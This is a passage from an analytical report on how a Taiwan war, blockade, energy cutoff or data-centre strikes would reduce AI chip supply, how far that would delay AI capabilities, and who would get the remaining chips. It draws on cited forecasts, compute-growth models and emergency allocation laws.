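| Intel | 2-nanometre-class PC chips, its own advanced packaging | Normal yields, expected from early 2027 | Most AI designs are for TSMC's processes |
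| Amkor in Arizona | Plant under construction | Packaging from early 2028 | Volume |

Samsung and Intel have the technology to make some AI chips. Both had 2-nanometre-class products on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC's customers did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). But they couldn't make Nvidia's designs without changing them, because engineers have fitted those designs to TSMC's processes. In July TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that it takes about five years to adopt a process, prepare capacity and reach high volume. TSMC has an interest in making that claim, and customers would cut corners in an emergency, but a rushed redesign would probably still take one to two years, followed by about half a year of production.

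Packaging will also take time to move. In June TSMC signed a ten-year agreement with the American packaging company Amkor to expand advanced packaging in the United States, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC, Amkor sign 10-year deal to boost advanced chip packaging in U.S.* (2026). Intel's packaging method may help sooner. Wei welcomed it as an alternative in July because TSMC's own packaging capacity was so tight that it limited customers' growth. TSMC therefore had no spare packaging capacity to make up for a loss.

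Meanwhile, Taiwan's capacity keeps growing. TSMC plans 13 new fabs and packaging plants there over the next few years, and five or six abroad. It expects its 2-nanometre capacity to more than double in 2027, and it starts each new process in Taiwan, close to its research engineers. Taiwan's share will therefore fall slowly, especially for the best chips. An I-Connect007 headline puts the American share of advanced capacity in 2030 at over 20%. A later TrendForce estimate, reported by SemiMedia, raised it to about 28%, which is still far less than American AI companies use.

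### What would each kind of conflict stop?

China could restrict Taiwan's trade without firing a shot. In a quarantine, its coast guard would claim the right to inspect ships and turn some back. In a blockade, its navy and air force would close the sea and air routes. An invasion would add missile strikes and fighting on the island.

| Scenario | What stops first | Effect on AI chips |
|---|---|---|
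| Quarantine | Some fuel and bulk chemicals | Little at first, because chips leave by air |
| Blockade | Air freight at once, gas within weeks | Deliveries stop almost at once, production within weeks |
| Invasion | Nearly everything | Production stops within days and may not resume for years |

A blockade or invasion would interrupt deliveries much sooner than a loss of wafers or gas would. If server assembly takes four weeks and happens abroad, data centres would receive only the chips that had already left Taiwan, and these would run out after about four weeks. The unfinished wafers might still be usable after a blockade, but many would be lost in an invasion.

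A quarantine is harder to assess, because its effect depends on whether China delays gas carriers or turns them away. If every inspection takes five days, Taiwan uses up five days of gas stocks once, and ships then arrive at the usual rate. If China turns back one ship in four, stocks keep falling until they run out. Insurers could make a mild quarantine worse by refusing cover, and shipowners by refusing to sail.

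In July 2026, China's coast guard and maritime agency expanded "routine" patrols east of Taiwan and simulated a blockade, according to TVBS's *紐時示警中共「準封鎖」！台灣天然氣僅撐11天 賴總統急兵推* (2026). Taiwan responded with exercises for an energy crisis.

### How long would the power last?

Taiwan imports 97% of its energy. By February 2026 it had about five months of oil in storage but only 11 days of natural gas, according to official figures in SETN's *封鎖啟示錄*. Gas provided 50.6% of its electricity, coal 31.2%, renewables about 15.4% and nuclear power 1%.

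The formula for survival time shows how much depends on the severity of the cut:

| Gas imports lost | Reduction in gas use | Stocks last |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | None | 44 days |
| 33% | None | 33 days |
| 100% | None | 11 days |
| 100% | 50% | 22 days |

Fabs could keep running after the gas ran out. TSMC uses about a tenth of Taiwan's electricity, and without gas the island could still generate about 49% of its normal supply. If the government kept TSMC fully supplied, everyone else would get about 44% of their normal supply. Coal stocks would last perhaps six or seven weeks. After that, Taiwan could generate about 18% of its normal supply, and keeping TSMC running would leave everyone else with about 9% of theirs. No government could sustain that for long, and a grid so dependent on sun and wind would struggle to provide the steady power that fabs need.

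Even a short power failure can disrupt a fab's production for weeks. Samsung shut its fab in Austin, Texas, during a winter storm in February 2021, when the local utility asked large users to stop. The power was out for days, but production didn't return to normal until about the end of March, because engineers had to restart and check the machines. Repeated failures could keep a fab shut almost permanently.

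The war in the Gulf partly tested how Taiwan would cope with losing gas imports. Qatar had supplied about a third of Taiwan's gas, so without replacements stocks would have lasted about 33 days after the last Qatari ships arrived. In April TSMC said that the government had secured enough gas through at least May and was looking for supplies from other regions. By late July the conflict had spread to the Red Sea and Taiwan had brought forward its winter planning, but domestic supply was stable (Chuang, 2026, *Taiwan accelerates winter energy preparations as Middle East conflict raises supply risk*). TSMC's third-quarter revenue reached $46.7 billion, above its forecast, which would have been very difficult with serious power cuts.

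Protecting against higher prices was expensive. Eco-Business' *Taiwan proposes record supplementary budget* describes a proposed $19.8 billion package, with nearly 70% of it for energy subsidies and investment.

Taiwan's economics ministry defended the chip supply chain as resilient in July, after Pat Gelsinger, a former head of Intel, warned that an energy disruption in Taiwan could devastate the world economy (Focus Taiwan's *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning* (2026)). Events in the Gulf only partly support the ministry, because Taiwan coped by shipping in gas from elsewhere, and a blockade would stop those ships too. TSMC's managers seem to take the danger seriously. When asked in January whether electricity could limit AI's growth, they said their first concern was Taiwan's power supply (Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*).

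### How could a war stop fabs outside Taiwan?

Fabs that are never attacked could still lose output. Wafers made in Arizona need Taiwanese packaging, and switching to ordinary contract packagers wouldn't remove the dependence. Taiwanese and Chinese companies hold over 70% of that market, according to Zeng (2026) of the research firm IDC. Memory makers also depend on Taiwan because TSMC makes some of the base chips for their HBM stacks, so a South Korean factory with plenty of memory chips could still run short of finished stacks.

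A wider war would threaten South Korea and Japan directly, since both host American bases and import most of their fuel by sea. South Korea makes most of the world's HBM, and Japan supplies packaging materials and mask blanks. If the war stopped these exports, Intel and TSMC's Arizona fabs would run short of supplies within months, even with new packaging plants nearby. China's fabs might keep working longer, but Japanese and Dutch companies would stop servicing their machines.

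### What would it cost, and how long would rebuilding take?

Estimates of the economic damage depend mostly on how much trade stops along with chip production. In 2022 the research firm Rhodium Group estimated that a blockade would put more than $2 trillion of economic activity at risk each year, before counting sanctions or military action. Bloomberg Economics published higher figures in January 2024. In its model, a blockade cut world output by 5% in the first year. A war involving the United States cut it by about 10%, or $10 trillion, with losses of 40% in Taiwan, 17% in China and 7% in the United States. The war scenario included the loss of Taiwanese chips, disrupted shipping, and trade barriers between China and the West.

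Such estimates far exceed the loss that Hulten's theorem implies from TSMC's sales. The company should sell about $176 billion worth of chips in 2026, so under the theorem, losing all of them would reduce world output by only about 0.15%. Much of the gap comes from the loss of trade with China, and the rest arises because nothing could replace the chips quickly.

Estimates of how long rebuilding would take vary even more. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a forum post written between mid-2025 and mid-2026, cites one estimate that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and another that world microprocessor production would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. The two estimates measure different things, since a rival could match TSMC's technology long before it matched its volume. Samsung and Intel may already be close in technology.

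The time needed to replace machines and buildings gives a rough estimate of how long output would take to recover. If Taiwan lost 180 EUV machines, replacing them would take just over two years of ASML's entire production at the capacity it plans for 2027, about 85 standard machines a year. A new fab takes about three years to build and equip in the United States, and reaching high yields takes longer. If the rest of the supply chain survived, output might recover in roughly four to six years, so recovery times of 20 months and 15 years both look extreme. Losing Japanese materials or TSMC's engineers would slow the recovery. TSMC's advantage reportedly depends on unwritten knowledge held by a fairly small number of people, some of whom could perhaps leave Taiwan.

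### How likely is a war?

The same post cites odds from Manifold, a play-money forecasting site, of 22% for an invasion by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. Its author thought the first figure was a bit high. Together they imply a 19% chance of an invasion in 2028 or 2029 if none happens earlier, or about 10% a year. If the 22% was spread evenly over about two years, roughly 12% would remain for 2027, since no invasion has happened so far. Play-money markets are weak evidence about rare events, but even a third of these odds would be alarming.

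The post's author doubts that these markets count blockades. Joseph Webster of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, regards 2028 and 2029 as the most dangerous years for a non-military energy blockade, in which China would intercept tankers and gas carriers to create a crisis (SETN's *中國不動武也能封鎖台灣？美專家揭「這2年最危險」、台北恐斷電*). A quarantine harms China less than an invasion and is easier to call off, so it is probably more likely.

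### Does AI make war more or less likely?

The "silicon shield" is the idea that Taiwan's chips protect it, because China would damage its own economy by cutting them off and the United States has a strong reason to defend their source. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, argue that AI is weakening China's reason not to attack. American export controls already deny China the best Taiwanese chips, so Beijing has less to lose. If its leaders believed that AI was about to give the United States a decisive advantage, they might see an attack as a way to slow American progress. They might also feel they had to act soon, because TSMC's American plants will eventually make an attack less effective. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick don't expect the United States to gain any meaningful independence from Taiwan before 2030.

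They also give reasons for doubt. Taiwan's status is above all a political question for the Communist Party, China's economy is fragile, and corruption scandals have raised doubts about its army. Xi Jinping has reportedly ordered the army to be ready by 2027, but that doesn't mean he has decided to attack. Chinese leaders may also think predictions of human-level AI are exaggerated, and they have put much of their effort into practical uses of AI such as robotics.

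An attack would also be an unreliable way to stop American AI. It would leave in place the chips already in data centres, and American companies own far more of those than Chinese companies do. China would lose access to Taiwanese chips too, and to any American chips it could still buy or smuggle. An attack for this purpose would therefore make sense only if Beijing thought that chips made in the next few years would decide who leads in AI, and that its own factories could catch up in that time. Few governments would start a war on such uncertain assumptions, though leaders who feared falling permanently behind might.

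China could instead use the chips as a bargaining tool. The forum post suggests that Beijing might impose a blockade or seize outlying islands, then demand looser export controls to end the crisis. This would require the fabs to survive. It seems a more realistic way for China to gain from the fabs than capturing them, since captured fabs would soon fail without foreign parts and service. Whether Taiwan or the United States should plan to disable the fabs before a capture is a separate policy question. Such a plan might remove one motive for an invasion, but it could also damage trust between the two governments.

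According to the post, a war, if one comes, may well start for reasons unrelated to AI, before either government takes advanced AI seriously enough to fight over it. In that case AI would have little effect on the chance of war but would greatly increase the damage from one. Moving production to Arizona would reduce that damage. It would also give Beijing less to gain from cutting off the chips and Washington less reason to defend Taiwan, so the move could raise or lower the risk of war.

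## How far would a chip shortage delay AI capabilities?

A shortage of new chips would usually delay AI by much less time than the shortage lasted. If deliveries of AI chips stopped for six months and then recovered fully, a capability otherwise due in 18 months would probably arrive one to two months late. Losing Taiwan's factories could delay it by about ten months to more than three years. In both cases, the chips already in data centres would keep running, and researchers would keep finding ways to get more out of them.

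### What a halt in deliveries does to installed compute

New chips add to installed compute, so a supply cut stops it from growing but doesn't shrink it. Suppose installed compute doubles every six months, as *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes in a model of AI progress. Without a supply cut, compute that starts at 1 reaches 2 after six months, 4 after 12 and 16 after 24.

If deliveries stop for the first six months, compute stays at 1 and falls six months behind. If deliveries then return to their old path, the only lasting loss is the one unit that never arrived. Compute is 3 instead of 4 after 12 months, and 15 instead of 16 after 24. The lag in months is

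lag = 6 × log₂(normal compute / actual compute)

which gives 2.5 months at month 12 and 0.6 at month 24. The lag shrinks because the missing unit becomes a smaller and smaller part of the total.

| Deliveries in the first six months | Deliveries afterwards | Lag at month 6 | Month 12 | Month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Return to their old path | 6.0 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| None | Whole path shifts six months later | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
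| Cut by 30% | Return to their old path | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Cut by 30% | Grow at the old rate from a lower level | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Chip deliveries can return to their old path only if chipmakers keep adding capacity during the shortage. A fab that runs out of a gas can still install new machines, and builders can finish the next fab, so capacity growth should stay fairly close to plan during a gas shortage. A halt in EUV machine deliveries would set back the whole path, because the missing machines would have made chips for years.

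The lag also fades more slowly if compute grows more slowly. If compute doubles only once a year, a six-month halt leaves it 4 months behind at month 12 and 1.9 months behind at month 24.

Chip failures make little difference in a short shortage. If 5% of chips fail each year and nobody can replace them, a six-month halt in deliveries leaves compute 6.2 months behind instead of 6. A two-year halt leaves it about 25 months behind instead of 24. Owners could offset some of the added delay by keeping old chips they would otherwise have retired.

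The lag begins only when the chips already in production run out. In the earlier example, that took 27 weeks after a loss of bare wafers but only about four after a loss of packaging film. A six-month loss of either does the same proportional damage, but with wafers AI companies have almost half a year's warning, which they could use to order chips from elsewhere or postpone less important work.

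### What attacks on data centres add

An attack on a data centre immediately removes installed compute. The 2026 war provided the first large example. Iranian drones hit three Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain, according to CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*. The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and water used to fight the fires caused more damage.

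Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that about six months after the strikes, AWS's Bahrain region was effectively offline and the company couldn't recover data stored only in one of its three UAE zones. But most customers had moved their work to other regions, and AWS's revenue reached a record in the second quarter. The strikes disrupted banking and payments, which run on ordinary cloud services. Nobody has published how many AI chips the strikes destroyed, but the loss was probably tiny compared with the world's total.

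By the same formula, a larger attack that eliminated 10% of the world's installed compute would immediately put total compute 0.9 months behind. If deliveries continued normally, the lag would fall to 0.2 months after a year. Losing 30% would cause a lag of 3.1 months at first and 1.4 months by month six. A 30% cut in deliveries over those six months would cause the same 1.4-month lag, because compute doubles in that time, so six months of deliveries equal the starting stock.

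A single company could be delayed much longer than the world as a whole. If one campus held a quarter of its compute, losing that campus would set the company back 2.5 months, unless it could rent a replacement. The Gulf's plans included this kind of concentration. The Middle East Institute's *The impact of the Iran war on the Gulf's grand AI plans* counts 8 to 10 gigawatts of planned AI capacity in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar, including a 5-gigawatt campus in the UAE.

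The UAE was quietly revising its plans for that campus by September, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). A smaller or later campus in the Gulf wouldn't necessarily reduce world compute. When chips are scarce, their owners can install them wherever power is available, so the lost Gulf capacity would matter mainly if other countries had no power to spare.

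### From compute to capabilities

A six-month delay in compute may delay capabilities by a different amount. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) relates compute to capability using the time horizon, a measure developed by the AI evaluation organisation METR. A model has a time horizon of one hour if it succeeds half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

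Their model has two equations. The first says that the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, A:

Y = F(A × C)

The second describes how algorithms improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute researchers spend on experiments. λ measures how much running more experiments helps, and a positive β means that better algorithms get harder to find. If E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate.

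Whitfill and his co-authors then use the fact that both compute and time horizons grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025. In their model, this can happen only if F is a power law, so that each 1% increase in A × C raises the time horizon by a fixed percentage, γ. If training and experiments also keep constant shares of research compute, then

growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

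The paper estimates γ at about 0.454 and takes λ/β to be about 0.95, so the time horizon grows about 0.89 times as fast as compute. If compute doubles every six months, the time horizon should double roughly every seven months, which matches METR's estimate at the time. If compute growth halves, time horizon growth eventually halves too.

Whitfill and colleagues tested the power law by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family share nearly the same algorithms, so differences in time horizon should come from training compute. On a logarithmic scale, a single slope for both families explained 91% of the variation, and 95% after they adjusted for models trained on an inefficient mix of size and data.

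This is only modest support for the model. All the evidence came from two families of AI models, and the researchers inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks. Gains also levelled off somewhat among the largest AI models, and allowing for this made the projected delays longer.

One forecast starts from OpenAI's spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI that can complete one-month tasks half the time would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. AI that can complete them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than the old trend suggests.

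The seven-year figure assumes a permanent slowdown, so it would be a misleading estimate of the delay from a war or fire. If growth halves permanently, a capability two years away takes four years and one five years away takes ten, so the delay is longer for more distant capabilities. After a temporary halt, growth returns to normal and the delay stops increasing.

In the model, algorithms also keep improving when the number of chips is fixed, at a rate that depends on λ, for which the paper gives no separate value. If λ is one half, algorithms become 1.76 times as efficient during a six-month halt, compared with 1.93 times normally. At month six, the time horizon is then 3.5 months behind where it would have been without the halt, mostly because training runs have half the compute they would have had. If deliveries return to their old path, the lag shrinks to about two months at month 12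 and about one month at month 24.

Gan's model gives a shorter delay at first. It covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The pace of progress is

dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^½

Here F is capability, K is installed compute and x is the share of that compute used for capability research. φ(F) rises tenfold over the period because better models speed up research. Since pace is proportional to the square root of research compute, a lab with half its normal compute works at 71% of its normal pace at any given level of capability.

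At full speed, the whole period takes 18 months. If deliveries halt for the first six months, capability is only about 0.9 months behind at month six. The delay then grows to about 1.7 months, because compute is still below its normal path and research is still slower. The period takes 19.6 months if deliveries return to their old path, or 21.7 months if all later deliveries also arrive six months late.

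The models differ mainly in the role they give compute. In Gan's model, compute only speeds up research, so progress continues at a slower pace. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, it also determines how large a model anyone can train, so a halt has a larger immediate effect. Gan's figures are assumptions, several taken from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, while Whitfill and colleagues fit theirs to past data. However, their model rules out AI researchers speeding up progress without more chips, an omission that has become more serious since 2025.

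In Gan's model, a shortage could also come too late to matter. Capability makes half its gains in about the first 15 months of the period and the rest in the last three. A loss of bare wafers that began with three months left wouldn't reduce deliveries until after the period ended.

### How much progress needs new chips?

Recent disclosures suggest that algorithms now contribute more than compute to AI capabilities. In December 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published data on its models' progress. Kaplan (2026), a co-founder of the company and its chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, made a similar point, according to 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026).

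机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that McCandlish also said most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that speed, about 32,000 H100s could complete 10²⁶ operations in three months. Data centres hold millions of chips that are at least as fast, so this is a small share of the world's installed compute. A halt in deliveries therefore wouldn't prevent anyone with a large data centre from training such models. But McCandlish was describing only most of the models, and a reply to backslashN in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that the largest may have used more.

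Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, reported how well OpenAI's models predict unseen text after pretraining, the first and most general stage of training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found in these data that prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Steady growth in compute would not normally produce such a sudden acceleration.

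But chips may have contributed more to the jump than it seems. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research and a lot of unused compute at once. The data also leave out later stages of training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) credits those stages with nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025.

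Other measures have sped up too. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that Epoch's capabilities index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizon increased by 40% that October. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts recent time horizon growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. If compute was still growing fourfold a year, time horizons were growing about 1.7 times as fast as compute, nearly double the ratio in Whitfill and colleagues' model, which assumed constant growth.

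Even so, progress may still depend on chips. According to the same post, growth is likely to slow once reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models learn from feedback on their attempts, takes up a sizeable share of compute. If so, the acceleration came partly from rapidly increasing the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and such increases would be much harder in a shortage.

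Finding better algorithms also takes compute, because researchers have to test their ideas. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

With the same amount of labour, halving research compute reduces the pace to 73% of what it was, almost the same as in Gan's model. METR estimated that AI caused 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli argues that the company probably increased its research compute at the same time, which would bring AI's share below half.

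AI research uses chips to run experiments and, when AI models do some of the work, to run those models. A chip shortage would affect only the experiments if human researchers did all the work. If AI models did all of it, halving compute would halve both the labour and the experiments, and research would proceed at half the pace. Automation makes research faster but also more dependent on compute. Companies could lessen this dependence by reducing the compute their models need to run.

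Some algorithms also need large training runs to be useful. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a technique that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run but four times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. If compute stops growing, researchers lose the extra benefit of larger runs. Davidson thinks this effect is small over a year or so. In another invented example, algorithms that seem 3.3 times as efficient when tested with more compute are still 2.5 times as efficient with the old amount.

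Progress from better data may depend less on new chips than other AI progress does. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Improvements in data made training 12 times as efficient, while improvements in the models made it 3.7 times as efficient. Companies can keep collecting and filtering data during a chip shortage, although they increasingly use AI models for that work, and those models need chips to run. The models in the study were also far too small to show whether data matters as much at the frontier.

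Overall, the evidence suggests that a short halt in chip deliveries would be less damaging than Whitfill and colleagues' model implies. It is less reassuring about a long halt, because researchers would have to keep improving algorithms for several years with a nearly fixed supply of experiments.

### Could a war speed AI up?

Governments often spend heavily on new technology during wars, so a war might speed up AI even while it reduced chip production. In Tadepalli's model, research labour would have to rise by 76% to make up for losing half of research compute. More funding could attract some engineers from other industries, but training new ones takes years, and AI researchers need the scarce chips too.

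Governments could have more effect by moving existing chips to research. In Gan's model, a lab at full speed puts half of its compute into capability research and much of the rest into serving customers. If it lost a third of its compute, it could keep its research pace by putting three quarters of the remainder into research. A government that treated AI as a weapon might order or pay for this shift. If the shift came before many chips were lost, research would go faster than in peacetime.

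Military work would also compete for chips. The Pentagon and other American national security agencies have little spare capacity to replace lost data centres, particularly in wartime, according to experts cited in Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026). The agencies might take over commercial data centres to run existing systems, which would leave less compute for developing new ones and could make those data centres targets. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they attacked Amazon because it supported the US military, according to Haranas.

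A war would restrict publication, travel and trade, which would slow the countries that are behind by limiting their access to the leader's ideas. In Gan's starting case, a country six months behind gets 81% of its initial progress from those ideas. The leader would also lose foreign ideas, though probably fewer.

More military spending would probably speed up AI most in a war that left chip supplies mostly intact, as the Gulf war has. In a war over Taiwan, governments could decide who used the remaining chips, but they could not replace the missing ones for several years, however much they spent.

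### How long might the delays be?

The table shows the estimated delay to a capability that would otherwise arrive 18 months after deliveries fall. These estimates are calculated from the two models and are not published forecasts. They assume that compute normally doubles every six months. Each range spans the two models' results, with λ set to one half in Whitfill and colleagues' equations.

| Scenario | Change in deliveries | Delay if deliveries return to their old path | Delay if the whole later path shifts |
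|---|---|---|---|
| One lost input, mostly replaced | 30% fewer for six months | About half a month | 0.8 to 1.1 months |
| One lost input, not replaced | None for six months | 1.3 to 1.6 months | 3.7 to 5 months |
| A year of reduced output | Half as many for 12 months | About 1.6 months | 2.2 to 3.2 months |
| Loss of Taiwan | 80% to 90% fewer for two years, then a slow recovery | Not plausible | 10 to 38 months |

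The helium and neon shortages had even less effect than the first row suggests, because the large chipmakers kept producing chips. Losing packaging film or service for EUV machines could do much more damage than the second row suggests, because replacing either would take well over six months.

The Taiwan row assumes that deliveries stay at 10% to 20% of their pre-war level for two years, then recover fully by the end of the fourth or sixth year. After four years, installed compute would be 38 to 41 months behind. Most of this lag doesn't depend on how fast compute would otherwise have grown. If compute would have doubled only once a year, the faster recovery would still leave it about 35 months behind.

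The delay in capabilities is much less certain. The low estimate for the loss of Taiwan is eight or nine months. It comes from Gan's model and assumes that algorithms become ten times as efficient every year, however few chips researchers have. If instead AI did nearly all the research and the pace of research rose and fell in proportion to compute, the delay could exceed four years.

Delays would also be longer for more distant capabilities, as in Whitfill and colleagues' forecast, because compute would stay far below its pre-shortage trend throughout the recovery. These figures all describe the world's total compute, so a company or government that obtained an unusually large share of the remaining chips could be delayed much less.

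## Who would get the chips that remain?

Most of the remaining chips would go to buyers who had already signed long-term contracts for them, mainly the big American cloud companies and the AI developers that rent from them. Makers of cheap phones and PCs would lose out first, along with AI companies that rent chips for short periods. China could fall further behind the United States or move closer to it, depending on which input ran short.

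### How suppliers share out a shortage

Suppliers usually serve contract customers first. When Qatar's helium disappeared from the market in March 2026, most suppliers in China stopped quoting spot prices so they could supply their long-term customers, according to Trivium China's *Beyond export controls*. Whatever is left goes to the highest bidder or to customers the supplier wants to keep.

A contract doesn't guarantee full delivery. A supplier that can make only 70% of what it has promised may cut every order by 30%. Customers who expect this have a reason to order more than they need, so a company that needs 100 chips might order 143 to receive 100 after the cut. If every customer does the same, the supplier can't tell how much they need. Suppliers therefore ask for money in advance, which favours the customers with the most cash.

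In April 2026 C.C. Wei said that TSMC's capacity was tight but that "we do not pick-and-choose or play favorites among our customers". AI companies were still getting a growing share. TSMC's revenue from high-performance computing, which includes AI chips, rose 20% in the first quarter and reached 61% of the total, while smartphone revenue fell 11%. Phone sales are usually weak at that time of year, so one quarter is limited evidence, but TSMC was also adding 3-nanometre capacity mainly to meet AI demand. Wei's statement may well be true, but a supplier that treats every order alike still sends most of its chips to the customers that placed the largest orders earliest.

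Reservations for other parts have a similar effect. Because so much substrate capacity is already reserved, a newcomer could get its fair share of TSMC's wafers and still be unable to package them.

### What governments can order

Governments can override this order of priority. The United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan all have laws that could redirect chips in an emergency.

| Country | Law | What the government can do | Main limit |
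|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Defense Production Act (1950) | Make companies accept defence orders and fill them first; allocate materials, services and facilities | Expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it |
| Taiwan | All-Out Defense Mobilization Readiness Act (2001) | Requisition goods during a mobilisation | Needs an emergency order from the president |
| Taiwan | Foreign Trade Act | Suspend exports in a war or shortage | Doesn't decide which domestic buyer comes first |
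| South Korea | Price Stabilization Act | Direct the production, delivery and export of a scarce product | Each order lasts at most five months |
| Japan | Emergency law on essential goods (1973) | Tell companies to produce or sell scarce goods; ration them in extreme cases | Written for shortages that threaten daily life or the economy |
| Japan | Economic Security Promotion Act (2022) | Subsidise chip plants and stockpiles | No power to put one buyer ahead of another |

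The Asian governments have used such powers for much simpler goods. Japan told mask makers to sell to the state in 2020, and South Korea controlled mask sales that year and sales of diesel exhaust fluid in 2021. Sharing out AI chips would be harder, because most are designed for one customer or work only in particular servers.

The American law is the most explicit about priority. Under Justia's *2018 US Code* (2018), the president can require a company to accept a contract that promotes national defence and to fulfil it before any other. The law's term "services" probably includes cloud computing, so the government could claim time on installed chips as well as new ones. The law also shields a company from damages if a priority order forces it to break another contract, so an AI company whose contract was broken would have little recourse.

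The government could move one military order to the front of Nvidia's queue much more easily than it could ration accelerators across the whole civilian market. Before rationing a material, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that the military can't meet its needs without disrupting civilian supply enough to cause real hardship. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes these findings as a condition for any use of the priority power, but the statute's wording requires them only for controlling a material's general distribution.

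Congress let the Act's original powers to requisition property and set prices expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, and the remaining powers lapsed briefly in late 2025. According to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026), a stopgap funding law signed in September 2026 extended them only to 11 December. A House bill would extend them to 2031 but limit priority orders to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. That limit would be fairly mild, since the president declares national emergencies.

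Recent administrations have mostly used the Act to fund production. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes grants for pipelines, power lines and coal plants. The closest precedent for chips is the pandemic, when the government gave vaccine contracts priority. An American order couldn't compel a fab in Taiwan, but it could bind TSMC's Arizona fabs and Nvidia, which decides who receives its finished accelerators.

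### Who lost out in the 2026 memory shortage?

Memory chips ran short in 2026 because AI companies wanted far more of them, not because a supplier failed. A war would shrink the total supply, so the 2026 shortage is an imperfect guide to who would get chips in a war, but buyers would compete in much the same way. Long-term agreements and committed AI orders now take about half of the world's memory capacity, according to IDC estimates in Faisal (2026), *Your Next Phone Could Cost 30% More*.

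IDC expects phone shipments to fall 14% in 2026 and another 12.6% in 2027, as Gangwar (2026) reports in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*. It expects PC shipments to fall 13.9% and then 11.2%, to 227 million, the fewest since 2005. Both markets would then be about a quarter smaller than in 2025.

Phone buyers will pay more in total for fewer phones. IDC forecasts an average price of $682 in 2027. Its earlier forecast for 2026, in Popal, Jeronimo and Reith's *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (2026), implies an average of about $455 in 2025. The average price would therefore rise by about half in two years, and total spending on phones would rise by about 13%.

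Buyers of cheap devices lose the most. IDC expects sales of phones under $200 to drop from 533 million in 2025 to 180 million in 2027. That drop of 353 million exceeds the expected drop in total phone sales, about 314 million, so sales of more expensive phones would rise, partly because some models will move above $200. Android shipments should fall 15.8% in 2027 and iPhone shipments only 2.8%, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. Cheap phones have little profit margin to absorb higher memory prices, and Apple can commit to much larger advance purchases than most Android brands can. *Think PC prices are bad now?* (Hunt, 2026) reports that the cheapest PCs are disappearing too and that IDC expects no relief until late 2028.

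AI companies kept expanding, but the shortage hurt some of the smaller cloud companies that serve them. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that contract prices for standard server memory were heading for about five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised prices by more than their costs had risen, so some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new data centres.

### Which AI companies would keep running?

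An AI company's position in a shortage depends on how long it controls its chips, whether or not it owns them. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone holds about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022 (Epoch AI, *Who owns the world's compute?*).

The companies that develop the leading models are a different group. The table combines estimates from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) with ownership information from its *AI Chip Owners*. It measures computing power as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips.

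| Developer | Compute used, end of 2025 | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Mostly Google's own |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Mostly Meta's own |
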